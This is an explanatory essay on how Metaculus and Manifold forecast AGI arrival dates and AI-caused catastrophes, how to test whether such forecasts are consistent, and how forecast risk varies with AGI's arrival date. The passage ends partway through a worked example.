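# Linking AGI Timeline Forecasts to AI Catastrophe Forecasts on Crowd Platforms

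## What do crowd platforms forecast about AGI and about AI catastrophe?

Crowd forecasting platforms are websites that combine the public's estimates of the chances of future events into one published figure. Two of the best known, Metaculus and Manifold, have many questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people can do. Some questions are about when AGI will arrive, and others are about whether AI will kill a large part of humanity, or everyone. The two sets of questions have different authors, wording and groups of forecasters, so their forecasts may not be consistent with each other.

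### How each platform gets its number

On Metaculus, users answer a yes-or-no question with a probability and a date question with a probability distribution across possible dates. The site combines these forecasts into a community prediction, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes as a "wisdom of crowds" style aggregation. For yes-or-no questions this is the median of users' probabilities, and for date questions it is the average of their distributions. Both give recent forecasts more weight. A rule of thumb among users is that a question with *n* forecasters needs roughly √*n* new forecasts before its community prediction moves much. By that rule, about 44 new forecasts can shift the predicted date on a question with 1,900 forecasters.

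Metaculus gives dates as a median with a range in brackets that covers only the middle half of the distribution. In August 2025, the forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032, a lower quartile of 28 November 2027 and an upper quartile of December 2041. The crowd therefore put a one in four chance on a date before that range and a one in four chance on a date after it, including 1.4% on dates after 2199, where the scale ends.

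Manifold is a betting market that runs on play money, called mana and written Ṁ. Users buy "yes" or "no" shares in a question, and the site displays the price of "yes" as a percentage chance. When *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* stood at 60%, for example, a "yes" share cost 0.60 mana and would pay out 1 mana if the event happened. A trader who thought the true chance was 75% would expect to gain 0.15 mana per share, and buying shares would push the price up. The price settles when nobody wants to bet further against it. A confident trader with a large balance therefore influences the price more than a doubtful one with a small balance, whereas Metaculus does not take stakes into account.

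Manifold also gives market creators a lot of discretion. The creator of the market at 60% promised to resolve it according to their own degree of belief if there was no clear result.

### What counts as AGI, and when the crowd expects it

In any forecast, AGI is whatever the resolution criteria (the written rules for settling the question) make it. Metaculus has two main versions. The easier one dates from January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of a single unified software system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

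- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a human in conversation, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award from an old chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schema challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
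- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

A system that does all this is "weak AGI" for short. The harder question, on "general AI", opened in August 2020 and has a higher standard: tasks that at least some humans can complete. The system must

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who actively try to unmask it;
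- control a robot well enough to put together a detailed model car from the instructions;
- average 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many academic subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

Both questions require a "unified" system. One system has to do everything on the list and be integrated enough to explain what it is doing, so a chatbot packaged with a separate game-playing program would not count. The exam-style items are probably the smallest obstacle by now, since GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, already scored 88.7% on MMLU. A Manifold trader betting against weak AGI in early 2025 cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" rule. For general AI, the model car looked like the hardest item at the time. Some of the remaining delay may also depend on whether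 anyone runs the tests.

Critics have called these criteria both too easy and too strict. All the tasks are short, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to do an office job that involves projects lasting weeks. But a system could also do every purely intellectual job in the economy and fail because it cannot assemble a toy Ferrari. Another worry is that many users ignore the criteria and enter a date for whatever they personally mean by AGI, which nobody can detect from the published median.

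Fixed criteria do provide some protection from marketing. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that the word had become a marketing term. A remark like Brockman's doesn't resolve either Metaculus question, because a company's description of its own model is not one of the tests.

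Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026. Their titles have changed over the years (the weak one used to be "Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known"), and the copies of its criteria that forum users have quoted differ on one clause, a limit on how many SAT exams the system may have in its training data. The Turing test, SAT and Atari requirements are otherwise the same in each copy. The dates have moved much more than the wording:

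| When | Weak AGI: median (middle half) | General AI: median (middle half) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 (Nov 2027 to Dec 2041) | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 to June 2045) | Anthony |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | February 2033 (Mar 2029 to June 2041) | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 (Sept 2026 to Nov 2029) | 8 November 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

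Within months, the median forecast for general AI moved more than two years earlier, and the late end of the range almost five. Forecasts have shifted sharply before: *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of expert forecasts, found that the mean Metaculus estimate had dropped from 50 years away to five over four years, though it also noted problems with the definition. Any comparison between a timeline forecast and a catastrophe forecast therefore needs figures from about the same month.

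A third Metaculus question, on the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligence, illustrates how much the exact definitions matter. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. In the second half of 2026 the median gap was 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weak AGI, gives about January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians do not strictly add in this way, and the superintelligence question has only 357 forecasters. Still, the order is odd if general AI is a step towards superintelligence. It makes more sense if forecasters think a system could become superintelligent before it meets the general AI question's robotics requirement.

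The nearest equivalent on Manifold is *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria. In April 2026 it had an expected date of 2036, with only 23 traders. That is three years later than the Metaculus median from June 2026, but the two crowds may hardly disagree, because an expected date is an average, which a few very late possibilities can raise. Moving a 5% chance from around 2033 to 2100 adds more than three years to the average and can leave the median unchanged.

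Most Manifold markets on AGI have looser criteria than this. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve yes if industry experts agreed in retrospect that the milestone had been met, and it stood at 29% in March 2025. One commenter refused to bet because they considered "industry experts" biased. A popular Manifold series has a separate market for each coming year and defines AGI as a system that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. It doesn't require robotics or specific tests. In early 2025, its prices implied a 47% chance of AGI before 2028, while Metaculus's median forecast for general AI was about mid-2030. Much of that difference could come from Metaculus's model car requirement.

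### The ladder of catastrophes

The disaster questions vary at least as much, and the differences are easier to miss because people tend to call all of them "AI doom". The mildest outcome is what Metaculus users call a global catastrophe, a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. That would mean more than 800 million fewer people. By comparison, the Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population.

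A 95% fall in the human population is near-extinction and would leave around 400 million people. In *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, lbiii (2024) chose a much more extreme threshold of fewer than 5,000 people alive for a set of questions on AI risk. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers complete extinction and has 1,700 forecasters.

Existential catastrophe covers extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. It is the outcome in the Metaculus question on how the risk from AGI depends on when it arrives.

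| Outcome | What the forecast is about | Community prediction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls 10% in five years | Any cause, by 2100 | 35% (Nov 2025) | jzima |
| Population falls 10% in five years | *If* it happens, AI is the cause | 25% (June 2026) | Metaculus |
| Population falls 95% | *If* there is an AI catastrophe, it goes this far | 30% (June 2026) | Metaculus |
| Fewer than 5,000 people | AI is the cause, before 2100 | 2% (Oct 2025) | lbiii |
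| Extinction | Any cause, before 2100 | 1% (Nov 2025) | jzima |
| Extinction | Any cause, five years after AGI | 1% (second half of 2026) | Metaculus |
| Existential catastrophe | AGI is the cause, for each arrival period | One figure per period | – |

The two middle figures from June 2026 come from the Ragnarök series, a group of Metaculus questions about what might cause a global catastrophe and how bad it would get. The 25% is the chance that AI is the cause if a global catastrophe happens, not the overall chance of an AI catastrophe. The 30% is conditional on an AI catastrophe having happened.

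If the cause and the deadline are the same, an outcome can't be more likely than a milder one that it includes. Extinction, for example, includes a 10% fall in population. A forecast for the milder outcome therefore sets an upper limit on the probability of the worse one, but no lower limit, and the upper limit is often too loose to be useful. If the crowd gives a 10% fall a 35% chance, extinction should get no more than 35%, but it could get 30% or one in a million.

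The gaps between forecasts for catastrophes of different severity depend on how resilient forecasters think humanity is, and the Metaculus crowd seems to think it is very resilient. In November 2025 it gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million by 2100. That implies a 78% chance that humanity would survive at least two more decades after losing about 95% of its population, so reading a forecast of near-extinction as a forecast of extinction ignores a large chance of survival.

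Forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, but only a 1% chance that humanity will go extinct from any cause by 2100. These forecasts are consistent only if at least half of the probability of such a collapse involves survivors who last until 2100, which seems implausible after so complete a collapse. However, the first question had just 76 forecasters, and a difference of one percentage point between two separate crowds is weak evidence of inconsistency.

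Deadlines matter less than one might expect, at least for AI risk. On another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate when the last person would die if an AI catastrophe wiped out humanity before 2300. In November 2025, the median forecast was July 2046 and the upper quartile was 2084. These forecasts imply that more than three quarters of the risk of human extinction from AI before 2300 falls before 2100, although only 71 people had contributed.

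Existential catastrophe does not really fit on the same scale, because it isn't defined by the number of deaths. Extinction always counts, but so would a permanent AI-run dictatorship with ten billion people alive under it. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if civilisation recovered. Forecasters can therefore give a high probability of existential catastrophe from AGI and a low probability of extinction, if they expect people to survive in most of the bad futures. Other forecasts about life after AGI give some hint of what they expect. In the second half of 2026, the median estimate of the human population five years after AGI was 8.79 billion, though only 41 people had made a forecast. The lower quartile was 8.4 billion, still slightly more than are alive today.

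In autumn 2025, the Metaculus crowd expected weak AGI by about October 2027 and general AI by about June 2033. On the question about arrival dates, it rated AGI as most dangerous if it came early. It also put the chance of human extinction this century from all causes, including AI, at about 1%.

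## What must hold for the two kinds of forecast to agree?

A forecaster could reasonably predict that AGI will come early, that early AGI would be very dangerous, or that the overall risk of catastrophe is low, but depending on the numbers, the three forecasts together may be inconsistent. A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could satisfy all of them. Checking coherence requires a few rules of probability, mostly about conditional probability, and no knowledge of AI.

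### Conditional probability

The conditional probability of a catastrophe given AGI is the chance of a catastrophe on the supposition that AGI arrives. With A for AGI arriving before some date, C for a catastrophe and a vertical bar for "given", the definition is

P(C | A) = P(A and C) ÷ P(A)

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. AGI arrives before 2035 in 400 of them, and 100 of those 400 also contain a catastrophe before 2100. P(C | A) is the share of the 400 early-AGI futures that contain a catastrophe, which is 100 out of 400, or 25%. The chance of early AGI *and* a catastrophe is much lower, at 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, because it is a share of all the futures. Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives the product rule, P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C | A), which here is 40% × 25% = 10%.

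Swapping the two events in a conditional probability gives a different number. If 160 of the 1,000 futures contain a catastrophe, the chance that AGI came early given a catastrophe is 100 out of 160, or 62.5%. Metaculus has both kinds of question. Forecasters assume AGI in the question about arrival dates and a global catastrophe in the Ragnarök question about causes. A conditional probability also doesn't imply causation. Unless the resolution criteria rule it out, a pandemic unrelated to AGI could have caused the catastrophe in some of those 100 futures.

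### Four tests on one set of forecasts

Here is an invented set of forecasts that includes the 400 futures above:

| When AGI arrives | Chance of this | Chance of catastrophe before 2100, if so | Catastrophes per 1,000 futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 40% | 25% | 100 |
| 2035 to 2099 | 30% | 15% | 45 |
| Not before 2100 | 30% | 5% | 15 |

The rule of total probability is that the overall risk equals the sum of the rows, each weighted by its chance of happening:

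P(C) = (0.40 × 0.25) + (0.30 × 0.15) + (0.30 × 0.05) = 0.16

Anyone who accepts the table has to put the overall risk at 16%. The sum is valid only if the periods don't overlap and together cover every possibility, and if "catastrophe" has the same definition and deadline in each row. The bottom row, which is easy to forget, is zero by definition if the question counts only catastrophes that AGI causes. If any cause counts, that row has to include the risk of nuclear wars and pandemics in a world without AGI.

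Platforms rarely have forecasts for every row. The top row alone is enough to set a floor under the overall risk:

P(C) ≥ P(A) × P(C | A)

In the example, the floor is 40% × 25% = 10%. The 600 futures outside the top row can only add catastrophes to the total, so an overall forecast of 7% would contradict the top row. A forecast of 60% would be compatible with it, because those 600 futures could contain anywhere from 0 to 600 catastrophes, which allows any overall risk from 10% to 70%. Failing this test is therefore much more informative than passing it. Moving the date later can raise the floor but never lower it. For AGI at any time before 2100, the floor is 14.5% (the 100 and 45 catastrophes in the first two rows).

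Nesting means that an event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it, as in the ladder of catastrophes. This also applies to deadlines, so a catastrophe before 2060 can't be more likely than the same catastrophe before 2100. In the example, neither extinction before 2100 nor a catastrophe before 2060 can have a probability above 16%. The floor follows from the same rule, because "early AGI and a catastrophe" is a narrower event than "a catastrophe".

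The risk given AGI before 2035 is 25%, while the risk given AGI before 2100 is 145 out of 700, or about 21%. These figures are consistent even though the earlier date has the higher risk, because the date is part of the condition and changing it changes which futures count. Nesting limits conditional forecasts only when they share the same condition. For example, the probability of extinction given early AGI can't exceed the probability of catastrophe given early AGI.

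Two Manifold markets contradicted each other in early 2025. Traders gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. Any disaster that kills 10,000 people has also killed 1,000, so the first figure shouldn't be higher. Each market had fewer than 15 traders. Both belonged to a series by the Manifold user scrooge mcduck, who complained in *scrooge mcduck's shortform* that extinction markets trade like opinion polls because nobody can collect on a "yes" share once everyone is dead. Death tolls seemed easier to bet on, and scrooge mcduck suggested that the chances should follow some sort of power law, as with plagues and wars, where the worst events are far larger than the mid-sized ones.

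The same user's markets with a 2040 deadline passed the test. In April 2025, the listing on *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* showed eight death tolls, with chances falling steadily from 78% for at least 100 deaths, through 36% for 10,000, to 7% for a billion. But the markets for the two deadlines contradict each other by more than the one-point slip. A disaster that kills 10,000 people before 2029 has also killed them before 2040, yet the chance was 56% for the earlier deadline and 36% for the later one. Prices may have fallen between the dates when the two figures were recorded, which would explain some of the 20-point gap, and with so few traders a single bet could account for much of it.

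The last test is for paired questions, where forecasters estimate the risk both if an event happens and if it doesn't. The unconditional forecast has to lie between the two answers because it is a weighted average of them. In the example, the risk is 25% if AGI arrives before 2035 and 10% (60 out of 600) if it doesn't. The overall risk of 16% is between them, whereas 8% or 30% would be impossible.

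Where the overall figure falls within that range matters too, since it determines the chance of the event itself:

P(A) = (P(C) − P(C | not A)) ÷ (P(C | A) − P(C | not A))

This gives (16 − 10) ÷ (25 − 10) = 40%, which matches the chance of early AGI in the table. If the overall forecast were 22% instead, it would still lie between 10% and 25%, but it would imply an 80% chance of AGI before 2035, twice the timeline forecast. Three catastrophe forecasts can therefore pass the pairs test and still contradict the timeline forecast. The formula is of little use when the two conditional answers are close together, because rounding one of them by a single point can change the result greatly.

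### How a bettor could profit from a contradiction

The traditional argument for these rules is that someone who breaks them would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, known as a Dutch book. The two Manifold markets for 2029 are a small example. A bettor could buy a "yes" share on 1,000 deaths for 0.55 mana and a "no" share on 10,000 deaths for 0.44, spending 0.99 in total. The "yes" share pays 1 mana if at least 1,000 people die, and the "no" share pays 1 mana if fewer than 10,000 die, so at least one share always pays, and both pay if the toll is in between. The bettor makes at least 0.01 mana per pair, but that is hardly worth a trader's time, and buying many pairs would move the prices.

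Exploiting a failure of the floor takes three bets. Suppose a forecaster accepts the top row of the table, with a 40% chance of early AGI and a 25% risk if it comes, but puts the overall risk at 7%. Suppose too that this forecaster will buy or sell any bet at those odds. The bettor then

- buys, for $7, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe;
- sells, for $25, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, on the condition that the $25 goes back to the forecaster if AGI doesn't arrive before 2035;
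- sells, for $10, a ticket that pays $25 if AGI arrives before 2035.

Returning the money makes the second ticket a conditional bet. It has no effect unless AGI comes early, so its fair price depends on P(C | A) alone. The bettor's gains and losses are as follows:

| What happens | Catastrophe ticket | Conditional ticket | AGI ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI, catastrophe | +$93 | −$75 | −$15 | +$3 |
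| Early AGI, no catastrophe | −$7 | +$25 | −$15 | +$3 |
| No early AGI, catastrophe | +$93 | $0 | +$10 | +$103 |
| Neither | −$7 | $0 | +$10 | +$3 |

The guaranteed $3 comes from the three-point gap between the 10% floor and the overall forecast of 7%. It would disappear if the overall forecast were 10% or more.

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed this approach independently in the 1920s. The textbook chapter *The subjective theory* presents the main result as a theorem named after both men. Under this theorem, betting odds are safe from a Dutch book if and only if they satisfy the axioms of probability. The "only if" half means that a bettor can exploit any odds that violate the axioms. The "if" half matters just as much, because there would be little reason to obey the axioms if a clever enough bettor could also guarantee a profit against people who did.

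This is weaker than it looks as an argument about losing money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an incoherent person can simply refuse to bet, or may never meet a bettor clever enough to exploit them. A confused opponent might even take the wrong side of every bet and hand them a sure profit. Bets that are acceptable separately may also be unacceptable together. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might happily take either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both.

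On the encyclopedia's more defensible reading, a Dutch book exposes an inconsistency in how someone values things, whether or not money changes hands. In the three-bet example, the forecaster's own odds make a $100 payout for "early AGI and a catastrophe" worth $10, but a $100 payout for any catastrophe worth only $7. These values are inconsistent because the second payout covers every case the first does and more. This reading suits Metaculus better than the financial one because Metaculus users don't trade with each other.

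The size of the guaranteed profit is also a useful measure of how serious a contradiction is. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten consistency checks to AI forecasters, including versions of nesting, the product rule and total probability. They scored each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a market that adjusts its prices as the bettor trades. They allowed for some noise, because an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next can still be useful. Their cut-off was 0.01, roughly the score for giving the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

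On that scale, the 55% and 56% on Manifold score about 0.0001, a hundredth of the cut-off. The 20-point gap between the 2029 and 2040 deadlines scores about 0.04, four times the cut-off. An error of the same size scores higher near zero, where most extinction forecasts are. Giving an event 1% and a narrower version of it 2% scores about 17 times as much as the same one-point error at 55%, but this is still well below the cut-off.

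### Incoherent, about different events, or wrong

Forecasts that break a rule are incoherent only if the events are related in the way the rule requires. The two Manifold markets for 2029 meet this condition because they had the same creator and differed only in the number of deaths, so at least one of their prices must have been wrong. The chance of 10,000 deaths could have been too high or the chance of 1,000 too low, and arithmetic alone isn't enough to tell which.

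Two forecasts can also look contradictory because they are about different events. The series by scrooge mcduck put the chance of an AI disaster killing a million people before 2040 at 25%. A similar market with three traders, *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths before 2040*, was at 10%. But the rogue AI market excludes harm that operators knew they were risking, which the disaster series could count as recklessness. The rogue AI market also adds together deaths from separate AI systems within 365 days, while the disaster series requires a single source. Neither event contains the other, so no nesting rule applies and both prices could be right. The same problem can arise within a single market. When a commenter asked whether a pandemic from an AI-designed bioweapon would count as an AI disaster, the creator had not decided, so traders may have been betting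 on different events without knowing it.

With AGI, the most likely mistake of this kind is to take the date from one definition and the risk from another. Suppose the 40% chance in the example is for general AI, and weak AGI has a 60% chance of arriving before 2035. Multiplying 60% by the 25% risk for general AI would give a floor of 15% instead of 10%. An overall forecast of 12% would then wrongly appear too low.

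Finally, coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. Halving every risk in the invented table lowers the total from 16% to 8%. The new set also passes all four tests, but the two sets can't both be accurate. De Finetti used to have his students set odds on Italian football matches, and he let the porter join in. The students presumably understood better than the porter how to avoid a Dutch book, but according to *The subjective theory*, he nearly always did best because he knew more about football.

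Coherence may still be a sign of skill. Paleka and colleagues compared AI forecasters' consistency with their Brier scores, which measure the squared error of probability forecasts. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, and on some checks, including ones for conditional probability, the correlation was above 0.9. The questions used for scoring all resolved within a few months in 2024, so this is only indirect evidence about human crowds forecasting decades ahead. When the researchers adjusted one forecaster's answers to remove contradictions, the answers became more consistent on the checks they had adjusted for, but no more accurate.

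## How does the forecast risk depend on when AGI arrives?

Crowds that have forecast the risk for several arrival dates think AGI would be more dangerous if it came sooner. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2029, but 15% if it arrived between 2060 and 2099. Their question grew out of an informal poll on two internet forums.

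### The forum poll of 2022

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, started the poll in September 2022. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), he noted that many surveys had covered AGI dates or the chance of catastrophe, but none he knew of had covered how the chance of catastrophe varies with the date AGI arrives. He asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people who work on AI risk discuss it, to estimate the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. Readers marked their answers on a scale from 1% to 99%, and their user names appeared alongside.

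The median forecast risk was 87% for AGI before 2025, 74% for 2025 to 2029, 65% for the 2030s, 46% for 2040 to 2059 and 34% for 2060 or later. Forty-seven accounts answered at least one of the five questions. Two belonged to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who hadn't realised that both forums showed the same poll, so his answers are counted once here. Two more accounts with similar names may also belong to one person, but merging them would change each median by at most three points.

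Of the 38 people who answered for both 2025–2029 and 2060 or later, 36 gave a lower risk for the later period. The median change was a drop of 39 percentage points. The other two each gave a risk 27 points higher for the later period (18% to 45% and 36% to 63%), and neither explained why in the comments.

The direction of the trend is probably more trustworthy than the risk levels. The respondents were self-selected readers of forums where AI risk is a constant topic, and 32 of the 41 who gave a figure for 2025–2029 put the risk at 50% or more. Seven of the other nine also gave a lower figure for the latest period than for 2025–2029. Most of their drops were ten points or fewer, but someone who starts at 3% can't go down by much. Respondents may also have had different systems in mind, because nobody replied when one reader asked which definition of AGI to use.

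### The Metaculus version

On 8 October 2022, less than a month after the poll began, Metaculus opened a question with almost the same periods, Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). Here AGI has arrived when a system meets the criteria of the general AI question, model car included. The period before 2025 has now passed, which leaves four:

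| When AGI arrives | Forum poll (opened Sept 2022) | Metaculus, early 2025 | Metaculus, Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2029 | 74% | 50% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 65% | 29% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 46% | 12% | 16% |
| 2060 to 2099 (poll: 2060 or later) | 34% | 8% | 15% |

Metaculus users gave lower risk estimates than the forum readers for every period, with the widest gap for the 2030s. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups, and part from the years between their forecasts.

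In the November figures, most of the fall in risk comes between the late 2020s and the mid-2030s, when it drops by about three percentage points per year of delay in AGI's arrival. It then drops by less than one point per year until 2050 and hardly changes after that. These rates are measured between the midpoints of the periods. In early 2025 the curve fell more steeply at the far end, but the figure for 2060 to 2099 has nearly doubled since then. That change is hard to interpret. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters, so it is unclear whether people who are good at forecasting next year are also good at forecasting the 2070s.

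Each risk figure is an average over a whole period, weighted towards the years in which forecasters think AGI is most likely. This creates an artificial step between periods. Taken literally, the risk is 50% if AGI arrives on 31 December 2029 and 28% if it arrives a day later. The step falls only ten months before Metaculus's median date for general AI, which was November 2030 as of the second half of 2026. A small change in the timeline forecast therefore moves a lot of probability from one period to the other.

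The first period also changes meaning as time passes. When the question opened, "2025 to 2029" included AGI within three years. By the end of 2026, only 2027 to 2029 remain, so an attentive forecaster should now give an answer closer to the one for the early 2030s. The median was 50% both in early 2025 and in November, possibly because few people had returned to update their forecasts. It might also be exactly 50% partly because some people enter that number when they have no idea.

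The question is scheduled to resolve on 2 January 2125. If forecasters treat that as the deadline, AGI at the end of 2029 leaves 95 years for a catastrophe to happen, while AGI at the end of 2099 leaves 25. The shorter window alone could lower the figure for late arrival. The window would matter little if forecasters expected any catastrophe to come soon after AGI, but they don't seem to expect extinction, at least, to come quickly. The community prediction on *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) was 2% in October 2025.

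Scoring can't determine how steep the curve should be, because AGI can arrive for the first time in only one of the periods, and the forecasts for the others can't be tested. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes more generally between a conditional forecast's correctness for observable conditions and its correctness for "counterfactual" ones. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032 and no catastrophe follows by 2125. That would count slightly against the 28% forecast, but it would be no evidence about whether 50% was right for 2029.

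### Manifold's markets on doom

Manifold has markets of the same form, but each has a single deadline, so none gives a curve. Manifold listed *Doom if AGI by 2040?* at 45% in April 2025, among the questions related to *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI is reached?*, and still had it at 45% a year later. An unchanged price can reflect a settled view or very little trading. The title also doesn't define "doom".

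The market whose page carried that list has 17 traders and uses a clearer definition, human extinction or similarly bad outcomes. The traders are forecasting AI researchers' median estimate of this risk once AGI exists. In April 2026 they gave a 25% chance that the median would be above 20%, so they mostly expected it to be less than half the 45% price. The 45% price could still be right, because there would be no researchers left to survey if AGI killed everyone quickly, and any who can answer will have seen humanity survive at least the early period.

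Another market allows a rougher but more direct comparison. On Manifold's *What will be true about AGI and longevity in 2040?*, 42 traders put the chance of no AGI by 2040 at 24% in May 2026, and the chance that AGI would be unaligned at 20%. Dividing 20% by the remaining 76% gives a 26% risk of unaligned AGI if AGI arrives by then. But "unaligned" covers much milder events than doom. An out-of-control AI must cause both a national emergency in at least one country and a significant slowdown in AI development, either through new regulation or because many AI researchers are dead. An AI takeover that ended civilisation before 2040 would presumably qualify, so doom by then should be less likely than an "unaligned" result. Both prices can be right only if much of the 45% is for doom after 2040, or for doom caused by people misusing an AI they control.

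On a third market, traders bet on whether humans will go extinct if superintelligence arrives by 2030. The price of "yes" was 32% in early 2025. The market's creator borrowed a design from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction by AI very likely. In this design, the market closes before the date it is about, and everyone gets their stake back. Until then, a trader can profit by buying "yes" at 32% and selling at 40%, which matters because nobody could collect winnings after extinction. The drawback is that traders bet on what other traders will think later.

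The condition was also unlikely to be met. In April 2025, Manifold's listing for *Will we get ASI before 2031?* showed a 24% chance of superintelligence before 2030.

The figures of 32% for a 2030 deadline and 45% for a 2040 deadline don't support the conclusion that later arrival is more dangerous. One market is about superintelligence and extinction, the other about AGI and doom, and "by 2040" includes AGI that arrives before 2030.

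### Reasons for a falling curve, and for a flat or rising one

The usual argument for a falling curve is that safety research needs time. elifland explained his answers by separating three ways in which humanity might avoid a catastrophe:

- Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, turns out to be fairly easy, and ordinary care is enough.
- Researchers solve it through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems.
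- Researchers solve it while governments and companies coordinate to slow development down.

He thought timing made little difference if the problem was easy. He thought it mattered most for the technical route, where extra years would allow more research and let the field train more people. He wasn't sure extra time would help the route that depends on coordination. Later arrival would probably bring more warning shots, smaller accidents that persuade people to take the danger seriously. But the leading developers by then could be less concerned about safety and harder to coordinate. His risk estimate declined gradually, from 60% for arrival in the late 2020s to 45% for arrival after 2060.

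Competition between developers is the other common reason to expect early AGI to be dangerous. If AGI arrives in the next few years, it will probably be because several developers were racing to build it, and developers who fear losing have less reason to stop for tests.

The curve could also be flat, with risk staying low if alignment is easy or high if it is nearly impossible. Both views appear in the forum poll. One respondent's risk estimate fell from 10% for AGI in the late 2020s to 9% for AGI after 2060, while another's fell from 92% to only 87% for AGI in the 2040s or 2050s.

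How much a delay reduces the risk therefore depends on how fast safety improves in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models mathematically how long to delay. According to the summary in Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, launching soon makes sense if safety progress is very fast, because the risk falls quickly anyway, or very slow, because waiting gains so little. Longer delays make sense only at rates in between. However, Bostrom weighs the danger against the benefits to people alive today, who might otherwise die before superintelligence could extend their lives. The optimal delay can therefore be short even when the risk is falling steeply.

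Most arguments that a later AGI would be riskier concern the conditions under which it would appear. Computing power gets cheaper over time. If something held back AI development while chips kept improving, the first AGI could be cheap to build and could improve very quickly because so much unused hardware would be available, a situation researchers call an overhang. More groups could also afford to build such a system, including careless ones. As elifland pointed out, a longer wait for AGI could, on some assumptions, also mean *less* time with systems that are powerful enough to be useful to study but not yet dangerous. Researchers might learn less about controlling strong systems from a decade with weak ones than from two years with nearly dangerous ones.

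*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines which arrival date for AGI would be best. Even if the forecast risk is lower for later dates, that wouldn't settle the question, because the Metaculus forecast covers only the risk from AGI. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics could still happen before AGI arrives, and a well-behaved superintelligence might help prevent them.

### Would delaying AGI lower the risk?

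On Metaculus, the forecast risk is 50% if AGI arrives in the late 2020s and 28% if it arrives in the 2030s. These are conditional forecasts, so the difference between them is not necessarily the effect of delay. Futures in which AGI arrives late may differ from the rest in many other ways, and some of those differences could explain the lower risk.

The blogger dynomight illustrates the problem in *Prediction market does not imply causation* with a market on nuclear war. In 2022, traders put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. The gap could have the obvious explanation, that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. It could also arise if the no-fly zone had no effect and declaring one merely revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would take other risks too.

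The same thing could happen with AGI dates. Suppose there are two kinds of world, equally likely. In "fast" worlds, simple methods lead straight to powerful AI that nobody understands well, and 60% of these worlds end in catastrophe whenever AGI arrives. In "slow" worlds, AGI takes many separate advances that researchers learn to control along the way, and the risk is 10%, again whatever the date. AGI comes before 2030 in 80% of fast worlds and 20% of slow ones. Out of 1,000 futures:

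| When AGI arrives | Fast worlds | Slow worlds | Catastrophes in all | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 400, with 240 catastrophes | 100, with 10 catastrophes | 250 out of 500 | 50% |
| 2030 or later | 100, with 60 catastrophes | 400, with 40 catastrophes | 100 out of 500 | 20% |

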